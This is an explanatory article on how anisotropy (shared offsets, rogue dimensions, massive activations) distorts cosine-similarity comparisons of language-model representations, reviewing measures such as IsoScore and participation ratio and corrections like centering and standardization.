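# How anisotropy distorts similarity-based comparisons of model representations

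## Representations, cosine similarity and anisotropy

A neural network represents each input as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. To judge whether a model treats two inputs alike, researchers compare their vectors, most often by the angle between them. Anisotropy is the uneven use of directions in that space. The vectors may share an offset, vary mainly along a few directions, or both. This complicates comparisons because a few large components can outweigh hundreds of small ones in a similarity score.

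Alignment researchers compare representations because a model's answers alone may not reveal how it computes them. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), for instance, examines how language models internally represent propositional facts, and comparing representations between models can test whether such a finding holds across them.

### From text to vectors

Much of the evidence comes from language models built on the transformer, an architecture that passes text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table. A layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. One part of the update, attention, brings in information from other tokens; the other part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language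 Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The running sum at a token's position is called the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). A token's representation at a given layer is usually the value of this sum after that layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it has 768 coordinates. Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so a very large component that enters early stays until a later layer cancels it.

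### The steps of a comparison

Comparing representations involves choosing the inputs and tokens, pooling the token vectors, preprocessing the result, scoring it and interpreting the score. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) followed all five steps to find out whether models trained on code organise programming languages around a central one.

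Diera and colleagues used 7,735 working solutions to shared competitive-programming problems, in 11 languages. At each layer, they averaged each program's token vectors into one vector, and they drew their main results from a layer near the middle of the network. They subtracted the mean vector and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters. They scored each pair of languages by the cosine between the languages' average vectors. With these controls, they found groups of related languages and no universal centre, and high-level scripting languages came closest to English problem descriptions. Earlier geometric studies had placed Go or the C family at the centre, but those studies also used different models and data, so centering alone may not account for the difference.

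The choice of tokens and pooling method can matter as much as the choice of similarity score. Some models produce extremely large values, known as massive activations, at a few tokens, so the result depends on which tokens are included. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested pooling in Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text. On ten sentences about unrelated subjects, such as cats, stock markets and quantum mechanics, the final state vectors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.9999, while the averaged token outputs had one of 0.453. Anyone who saw only the first number would conclude that the model could not distinguish the subjects.

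### Cosine similarity, covariance and principal components

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where n is the number of dimensions and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles: in 100 dimensions their cosine is typically within about 0.1 of zero. This is why a cosine of 0.5 looks impressive. The formula is also a plain sum with one term per coordinate, and a coordinate with values ten times as large as the others' contributes a term a hundred times as large.

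The covariance matrix describes how the vectors vary around their mean, and has one row and one column per coordinate. Its diagonal holds each coordinate's variance, and the entry for two different coordinates is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Principal component analysis finds new axes for the vectors. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The variances along these axes, λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and they add up to the total variance.

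Adding the same vector to every representation can change every cosine similarity, but it does not change the covariance or the principal components. This is because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, while covariance measures variation around the mean.

### Two forms of anisotropy

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found both forms of anisotropy in older representations such as word2vec, which assign each word a fixed vector. The word vectors shared a mean vector whose length was between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. After the mean was subtracted, much of what remained lay in roughly 10 of the 300 directions. Mu and Viswanath treated the two forms separately, subtracting the mean and then deleting the top few directions.

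In transformer language models, either form of anisotropy can sit in a single coordinate, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called a rogue dimension. They pointed out that a coordinate with a large, nearly constant value raises the average cosine, while the other coordinates determine how the cosine differs between pairs. A coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance leaves the average unchanged but accounts for most of the differences between pairs. Two made-up examples in 100 dimensions show the size of these effects.

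In **example (a)**, all vectors share an offset. The first coordinate is always 10, and the other 99 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a random pair, the first coordinate adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the numerator of the cosine. The other 99 products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically within 10 or so of zero. Each squared length is about 100 + 99 = 199, so the cosine is close to 100/199, or about 0.50. Nearly all pairs land between 0.4 and 0.6, although the vectors have nothing in common except the constant. Subtracting the mean makes every first coordinate 0, and the cosines fall to around 0.

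**Example (b): a high-variance direction.** The first coordinate now has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the other 99 are as before. The average cosine of random pairs is near 0 because positive and negative products in the first coordinate balance out. But two vectors with first coordinates of 10 and 10 have a cosine of about 0.5, and two with 10 and −10 have about −0.5. If the first coordinate follows a bell curve, the cosine has the same sign as the product of the two first coordinates in about nine pairs out of ten. The first coordinate holds half of the total variance but produces 99 percent of the variance in the inner products (10,000 of 10,099), because each coordinate contributes the square of its own variance. Centering does nothing because the mean is already zero. Only shrinking or deleting the coordinate helps, and that also weakens or removes any real information in it.

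So an offset mostly distorts the scale of the scores, while a high-variance direction distorts their order. The order in example (a) also changes slightly, because a vector whose other 99 values happen to be small lies closer to the shared axis and looks somewhat similar to everything. But a high average cosine doesn't prove that the ranking is useless. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) measured an average cosine of 0.46 between random moments of speech in the model XLSR-53, with almost no negative values. They then used cosine to search 1,000 recordings for spoken words. On average, 54.7 percent of the top ten results contained the word, against 16.8 percent with a standard acoustic representation. They chose the best layer after seeing the results, and the baseline used a different kind of vector,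 so the experiment doesn't show how much better the search would work without the anisotropy.

Some similarity scores are unaffected by an offset shared by all the vectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) contrasts two ways of comparing languages inside a model. One correlates each neuron's activations across translated sentences, which removes the offset because correlation subtracts the mean. The other finds nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which does not remove it. The offset was substantial at the layers studied, where the average cosine similarity between random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

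### Measures of anisotropy

The random-pair cosine is the oldest of the usual measures of anisotropy in contextual language models. It is the average cosine between the representations of randomly chosen tokens or inputs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced it for three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a "narrow cone", and used the average as a baseline to subtract from measured similarities. For example, if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of one word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than random words are on average.

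The mean-norm ratio divides the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors. It is close to 1 when a shared direction dominates and close to 0 when the vectors cancel out. The ratio carries nearly the same information as the random-pair cosine, although Diera and colleagues call the two complementary. If all vectors have the same length, the average cosine of independent pairs equals the square of the ratio. In the three code models that Diera and colleagues tested, the lowest ratios across layers were 0.97, 0.85 and 0.92. Their squares are 0.94, 0.72 and 0.85, close to the lowest random-pair cosines of 0.94, 0.74 and 0.84.

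This identity also helps interpret a result in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024). They measured the average cosine in text, speech and vision models and tested whether it correlated across layers with the length of the mean vector. In several models, including the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base, they found no significant correlation, and they took this as evidence of anisotropy that a shared drift does not explain. But the length of the mean needs to be divided by the length of the vectors. A layer can have a longer mean and a lower average cosine if its vectors have grown by a larger factor than the mean, so the lack of correlation does not rule out a shared drift.

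The remaining measures start from the covariance. PC1's variance share is λ₁ divided by the total variance. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the vectors really use:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The participation ratio equals 1 when all the variance lies along one line and n, the number of dimensions, when every direction has the same variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" version of a matrix's rank, since a direction with little variance counts as only a fraction of a dimension. Measuring it takes many inputs, because 50 sentences cannot give a value above 49, however evenly a model spreads its representations.

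Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, start from the strict definition of isotropy, under which all directions have equal variance and no correlation. Their score rotates the data onto its principal axes, rescales the list of variances to a standard length and measures how far that list lies from a list of ones. A final rescaling gives 0 for a line and 1 for a perfectly even cloud. The steps look elaborate, but the algebra collapses to

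IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1) / (n − 1)

so the two measures always rank clouds of the same dimension identically. For the examples above, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | (a) Constant coordinate | (b) High-variance coordinate | Form it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-pair cosine | 0.50 | 0 | Common offset |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0.71 | 0 | Common offset |
| PC1's variance share | 0.01 | 0.50 | High-variance direction |
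| Participation ratio | 99 | 3.9 | High-variance directions |
| IsoScore | 0.99 | 0.03 | High-variance directions |

All of this assumes that the analyst subtracts the mean before computing the variances. Otherwise, the top component's share is about 0.50 in both examples, so it doesn't distinguish them. Ethayarajh's first-component share comes from uncentered vectors, so it reflects both forms. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of diversity in language model outputs, centers its embeddings before computing the participation ratio and notes that the mean direction otherwise dominates.

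Rudman and colleagues argue that the random-pair cosine does not measure isotropy at all, because centering brings it to its ideal value whatever the variances are. By their definition, example (a) is almost perfectly isotropic. They are right about variance, but their definition ignores an offset that changes every raw cosine, so anyone who plans to use raw cosines needs both the random-pair cosine and a measure of variance. The choice of measure also affects conclusions about real models. Random-pair cosines had suggested that later layers are more anisotropic than earlier ones, but Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 throughout GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, with no significant decline in the later layers.

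Other models show the same split. Parupudi (2026) measured nineteen text encoders in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. Multilingual-E5-large had a random-pair cosine of 0.707, but its most variable coordinate held only 0.2 percent of the variance. Qwen2.5-7B had a lower cosine, 0.572, but a single coordinate held 15 percent of the variance. GPT-2 had both problems, with a cosine of 0.996 and 41 percent of the variance in one coordinate. Parupudi conflates the two forms when explaining why cosine fails, arguing that when one direction holds most of the variance, all vectors point along it and the angles between them shrink toward zero. That happens only if the vectors also share an offset. If their mean is zero, half of them point the other way, as in example (b).

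Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, tested whether changing the average cosine similarity of representations also changes their isotropy, and vice versa. They trained nine open models further on text in African languages, penalizing high cosine similarity in the final layer in some runs and low isotropy in others. In Qwen3 8B, the cosine penalty cut the average cosine by 0.691 and left the IsoScore unchanged. This is weak evidence that the two can change separately, because even the isotropy penalty moved this model's IsoScore by only 0.001. Llama 3.1 8B is a better test because its IsoScore responded more to the isotropy penalty, rising by 0.027. The same penalty lowered its average cosine by 0.049, of which ordinary further training accounted for 0.020. The cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.202 and the IsoScore by only 0.003.

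## Where dominant directions come from and what they do in the model

Transformer language models produce dominant directions in at least two ways. Enormous values appear at a few tokens, such as the first one in a text, and fairly large values appear in a few coordinates at most tokens. Researchers often call both outliers, but they arise differently and play different roles in the model.

### Massive activations

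*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the layer's output. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was about 2,600 and the median magnitude was 0.2. The massive values were in only two of the 4,096 coordinates and at two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

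A single token can therefore dominate the variance of a whole text. The two massive values at LLaMA2-7B's first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a squared length of about 8.8 million. If every coordinate of an ordinary token's vector had a magnitude of 0.5, more than twice the median, its squared length would be about 1,000. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the first token would account for about two-thirds of the total variance, and PC1 would point almost exactly along that token's vector.

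*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward networks add them to the residual stream, and one or more blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the values appear at layer 2 and disappear at layer 31.

The early feed-forward network amplifies one particular input direction. If x is the token's normalized vector and s is a unit vector in that direction, the output in coordinate k is roughly

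outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

where λₖ is very large for a few coordinates. These coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. The first token lines up with s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token of the vocabulary in first position, more than 98 percent of them produced massive activations in all seven models.

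Exactly what triggers the massive values is still under study. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input, and finds that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. Their effect is clearer. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the first token's vectors across different inputs to Qwen3-4B, and found that they pointed in nearly the same direction from the layer where the massive values emerged onward.

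### Attention sinks

Attention gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and the weights add up to 1. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of this weight whether or not it is relevant. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found sinks at the first token, punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", even in models that combine standard attention with a linear form that needs less compute.

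Massive activations help create sinks through normalization. Before attention, the model rescales each token's vector to a standard length. If two coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's original length, rescaling shrinks the others almost to zero, which leaves nearly the same vector at every token with massive activations. Attention weights depend on the match between a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each available token. A sink therefore has a nearly constant key, which queries can match in any text.

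Sinks may be useful because attention weights must add up to 1, even when an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) has little to contribute. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, which are the vectors that attention adds up. Weight on a sink therefore adds little to the output and reduces the contribution of other tokens. The share of attention going to sinks varied from 20 to 95 percent, so the massive activation's effect on the attention output depends on the context, even though the activation itself stays constant.

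However, sinks do not require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalization after each block reduced it to 520, and replacing normalization with a bounded function of each coordinate reduced it to 153. Sinks remained common in both variants, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was no worse. Turning off weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse. Models of nearly equal quality can differ more than twentyfold in their largest activations, so a similarity score that depends heavily on those activations will partly reflect such design choices.

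### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

Sun, Chen and colleagues also checked whether massive activations are the same as the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. A coordinate counts as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 at more than 6 percent of tokens and 25 percent of layers, in more than 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such coordinates and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them contained massive activations. A coordinate that is huge at two tokens in 4,096 cannot reach the 6 percent threshold through those tokens alone, and the lack of overlap shows that, at least in these two related models, it is not large at enough other tokens to reach it.

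In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for similar coordinates in the last layer of eight models. They ran 50,000 text fragments through each model and ranked all the activations by magnitude. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median activation was in the top 1 percent. They then measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly when they set these dimensions to zero, and when they kept only these dimensions.

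| Model | Outlier dimensions | Full model | Without them | With only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

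Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens instead of 7,504, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments.

This happens because the model scores each candidate token by taking the inner product of the token's output vector and the last-layer vector. In several outlier dimensions, the output vectors' values correlate with word frequency, so large activations there favour common words. Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions, and for the words they favoured most, they contributed about as much to the score as the other 5,084 dimensions together. When a rarer word fits the context, the other dimensions can outweigh the outliers.

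The frequent-word account fits five of the eight models well. OPT and Gemma barely relied on their outlier dimensions. Stable-12B did rely on them, but without them it predicted fewer distinct tokens, while the other models predicted more. In most cases, the last layer's outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, so the account does not necessarily explain a dominant coordinate in a middle layer.

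### Token frequency, the optimizer and self-attention

A common offset can also spread over many coordinates, and researchers disagree about where it comes from. The oldest explanation is token frequency. Godey and colleagues trace it to Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). In training, plain gradient descent moves the output vector of token i in proportion to

(yᵢ − pᵢ) h

where h is the final representation, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the token, and yᵢ is 1 if the token is correct and 0 otherwise. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its vector away from h. If the representations h share an offset, the vectors of rare tokens all drift the same way.

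But the terms (yᵢ − pᵢ) add up to zero over the vocabulary, so these steps leave the average output vector unchanged. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) argues that this causes anisotropy by enlarging the updates of rare words relative to those of common ones. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) explains that the running estimate is largest just after a rare token appears and then decays until the token appears again, so downward pushes in between produce larger steps than their gradients alone would.

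Token frequency and the optimizer explain anisotropy in the tables of token vectors better than they explain it in the layers between those tables. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a more general account in which training amplifies a few directions that are already prominent. In several language models, they found that an unusually large part of the training gradient lay along directions extracted from the activations.

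Godey and colleagues argue that frequency cannot fully explain anisotropy, because models that read characters or bytes are anisotropic too. But bytes also have very uneven frequencies, so the paper's results for speech and images are stronger evidence. Every layer of the speech models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2, while most convolutional image networks, which have no self-attention, were close to isotropic.

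Godey and colleagues looked for a cause of anisotropy in self-attention. They added offsets of different sizes to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, and larger offsets made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. In saved checkpoints from one BERT training run, the average query and average key drifted along a shared line while attention became sharper. They suggest that training favors sharp attention and that the drift helps by increasing the query-key scores. But larger scores sharpen attention only if the differences between them also grow, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. The differences can grow, for example, when a larger average query multiplies existing differences between keys.

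Machina and Mercer (2024) replied in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large models in the Pythia family have isotropic embedding spaces, and they linked this to what the final normalization layer learns in training. Godey and colleagues' own data also include an exception, an image transformer called MiT. These cases refute the claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers, if "inherent" means that every transformer must be anisotropic. They don't rule out the weaker claim that self-attention encourages anisotropy.

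How anisotropic a model is also depends on the layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that a few principal components held at least 95 percent of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, and that the variance spread out again in the last layers. A model can therefore be highly anisotropic in its middle layers even if it is nearly isotropic at its output.

### Variation across models and layers

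Li and Subramani found the same pattern in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, while BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 concentrated their variance more gradually. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000 in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B they grew slowly and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. In models with huge middle-layer activations, one or two components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while in the other models it took hundreds.

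Sun, Chen and colleagues did find massive activations in Llama-3-8B, despite these figures, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of its vocabulary produces them when placed first. Li and Subramani measured activations only at selected words in each sentence. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special start marker before the text, so the massive activations would occur at the marker rather than at a word. Qwen models have no such marker, so massive activations can occur at the first word of a sentence. This probably explains part of the contrast, but not all of the difference between the two families, since Delisle and Tan found that skipping the first token removes PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B.

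The anisotropy of token vectors differs between models even before the first layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured it in the embedding tables of six recent models, and the value for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times the next highest.

### Importance to the model and information about the input

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94 percent. So the model needs these values but hardly uses the small differences between inputs.

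The second result matters more for measurement. A comparison of inputs should detect differences between them, and a component that is constant across inputs contains none, even if the model fails badly without it.

Directions with little variance can hold a lot of information about the input. Li and Subramani's linear classifier identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 95.9 percent accuracy at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two components dominate. It reached 97.4 percent in Llama-3-8B, where the variance is much more spread out.

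A direction's importance to the model therefore does not determine whether a comparison should include it. A direction can also contribute a large share of a similarity score without being important to the model, as Timkey and van Schijndel found when they removed individual dimensions from models. It is harder to decide whether to include outlier dimensions in the last layer than massive activations, because the outlier dimensions do vary with the input, partly according to how common the predicted next word is. This variation is relevant when comparing what two models are about to predict, but when comparing meaning, it could make two unrelated sentences look similar because "the" comes next in both.

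## How a few dimensions take over cosine similarity

How much a coordinate contributes to cosine similarity depends only on the size of its values, not on whether the model uses it. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each coordinate contributes to a score. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for four older transformers and found that one to three of the 768 coordinates often contributed most of the score. Later studies found the same problem in some current models and tested whether other similarity measures avoid it.

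### The contribution of each coordinate

Coordinate i contributes

contributionᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the cosine of u and v, and the contributions of all the coordinates add up to the cosine. Averaging one coordinate's contribution over many random pairs gives its part of the random-pair cosine. In example (a), where one of 100 coordinates is always 10, that coordinate supplies the whole average of 0.50.

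The same sum can also separate one large coordinate from all the others. Let mᵤ be the share of u's squared length that lies in the large coordinate, and mᵥ the same share for v. If the coordinate has the same sign in both vectors, then

cos(u, v) = √(mᵤmᵥ) + √((1 − mᵤ)(1 − mᵥ)) × cos(rest)

where cos(rest) is the cosine computed from the other coordinates alone. If both shares are 0.9, the large coordinate contributes 0.9, and everything else in the two vectors can only move the score between 0.8 and 1. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses the extreme case to explain why certain tokens in image models look alike across unrelated images. Adding the same ever-larger value to one coordinate of any two vectors makes them point in the same direction.

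A dominant coordinate can also lower a score. If it holds 90 percent of u's squared length and is zero in v, it adds nothing to the dot product but makes u longer, so the cosine falls to about a third of what the other coordinates alone would give.

### Rogue dimensions in four transformers

Timkey and van Schijndel studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through each model in 128-token pieces and drew 500,000 random token pairs. For every layer, they computed the pairs' average cosine similarity and each coordinate's share of it.

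A single coordinate supplied 99.0 percent of the average cosine in XLNet's layer 10 and 99.6 percent in layer 11. In the final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. A value of 180 adds 32,400 to a vector's squared length, while the other 767 coordinates together add about 460. In GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 81 percent of the average cosine in layer 11 and 97 percent in layer 12. In the older word vectors word2vec and GloVe, the average cosine was low, and no coordinate supplied much more than a tenth of it.

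When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh had found that in late layers, two occurrences of the same word are hardly more similar than two random words. With those coordinates removed, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random words in all layers.

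Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates rather than being a global property of the space. That conclusion fits their four models better than it fits transformers in general. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the same per-coordinate split to sentence vectors, which average the vectors of a sentence's tokens. In the output layer of XLM-R, one coordinate contributed 0.89 of an average cosine of 0.99. In the output layer of multilingual BERT, the average was 0.61, but no coordinate contributed more than 0.03. Anisotropy of that kind is spread over hundreds of coordinates, so deleting a few would barely reduce it.

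### Why the average and the ranking need separate tests

As examples (a) and (b) showed, a coordinate can raise the average cosine without deciding which pairs score higher, or the reverse. It can also do some of both. Suppose that all vectors have been scaled to length 1, and that a coordinate then has mean μ and variance σ². For independent pairs, its contribution to the cosine has

average = μ²

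variance = σ⁴ + 2μ²σ²

The term 2μ²σ² is zero for the large coordinate in both examples, because σ = 0 in (a) and μ = 0 in (b). The term matters when a coordinate has a large mean and also varies a little. Suppose the first coordinate in example (a) keeps its mean of 10 but has a standard deviation of 1, like the other 99. It then holds only 1 percent of the total variance but produces roughly 40 percent of the variance in the cosines, because the large mean of one vector multiplies the small deviations of the other.

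Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test. They deleted the coordinates with the largest average contributions, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and measured the squared correlation between the original and new cosines, which is the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain. A high value means the remaining coordinates already determined which pairs looked similar.

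| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Variance explained without top coordinate | Variance explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 96.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.696 | 66.6% | 59.1% | 31.9% |
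| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The two tests can give different results, so one cannot replace the other. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate supplied three-quarters of the average cosine, but the cosines computed without it still explained 82 percent of the variance. In layer 11 of BERT, the average cosine was much lower, at 0.506, yet deleting one coordinate left almost nothing of the original ranking. Checking only the average would have made the problem look worse in GPT-2 than in BERT.

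Newer models differ from each other in the same way. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. But two principal components hold 98 percent of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while it takes 3,477 to reach the same share in OPT-6.7B.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the deletion test with Euclidean distance, the length of u − v. A common offset cancels in the subtraction, so only variance matters, and they deleted the coordinates with the most variance. In BERT's last layer, distances computed without the top coordinate still explained 99.0 percent of the variance in the original distances. One coordinate in that layer strongly affects the cosines, but none has a dominant variance. The term 2μ²σ² would produce this pattern. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances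 computed without the top three coordinates explained only 0.2 percent of the variance.

Some of the published figures may be wrong. The Euclidean results for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine results in every layer, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The 2.8 percent for XLNet is therefore less reliable than the 4.6 percent for BERT. The figures for deleting three and five coordinates are also identical in every transformer layer, so the last column of the table may actually show the results for deleting five.

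### Rogue dimensions and the model's predictions

If a model relied mainly on its rogue dimensions, a cosine that reflects them would still fairly summarize what the model does. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this reliance by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured how much this changed the model's predicted word probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and averaged the result over 10,000 predictions per model.

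In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity (rogue dimensions) hardly changed the models' predictions. The mismatch was weaker in BERT's last layer. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but not nearly in proportion to their influence on cosine.

A huge coordinate can still have little effect if the learned weights that later multiply it are small. In the last step, it can also add nearly the same amount to every candidate word's score, which barely changes the probabilities. Cosine similarity is computed without these weights.

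In all four models, the rogue dimensions took unusual values at full stops, at the first position in the text, or at both. From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, two tokens that were each first in their text had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. A raw cosine therefore partly measures whether both tokens are first in their texts. Massive activations in newer models also occur at first positions and full stops.

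Other experiments limit the claim that rogue dimensions have little effect on a model's behavior. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions, which contain fewer than 0.0001 percent of the parameters, badly disrupts six models of the BERT family. The effect varied in four other models, including GPT-2 and XLNet. The paper attributes the damage to large scaling factors and biases in the same coordinate throughout the network, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time, near the output. The number of coordinates removed may also matter, since Macocco and colleagues measured large drops in accuracy after removing all of a last layer's outlier dimensions together.

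Fine-tuning can also put useful information into an outlier dimension. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), a simple threshold on one outlier dimension performed a task almost as well as the full model for ALBERT, GPT-2 and two small Pythia models. The finding that cosine similarity and behaviour depend on different coordinates therefore holds for particular models and layers, and researchers need to test whether a coordinate is irrelevant in their own model before deleting it.

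### Corrections tested against human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether removing the influence of rogue dimensions makes cosine a better measure of meaning. They used 4,577 word pairs from four collections, which people had rated for similarity or relatedness. The ratings were for words without context, so they represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the cosines and the ratings, which compares only the order of the pairs.

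They compared the raw vectors with four transformed versions. The first was centered, and the second used Mu and Viswanath's method of removing the top components, in this case seven. The third, standardization, centers the vectors and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The fourth, ranking, replaces each value in a vector with its rank among that vector's values.

Standardization did best overall, beating the raw vectors in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Centering alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have such high variance that they still determined the ranking after their means were subtracted.

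Top-component removal did poorly in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but removing components did not significantly help in GPT-2's last layer, regardless of how many were removed. Ranking improved results in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or top-component removal.

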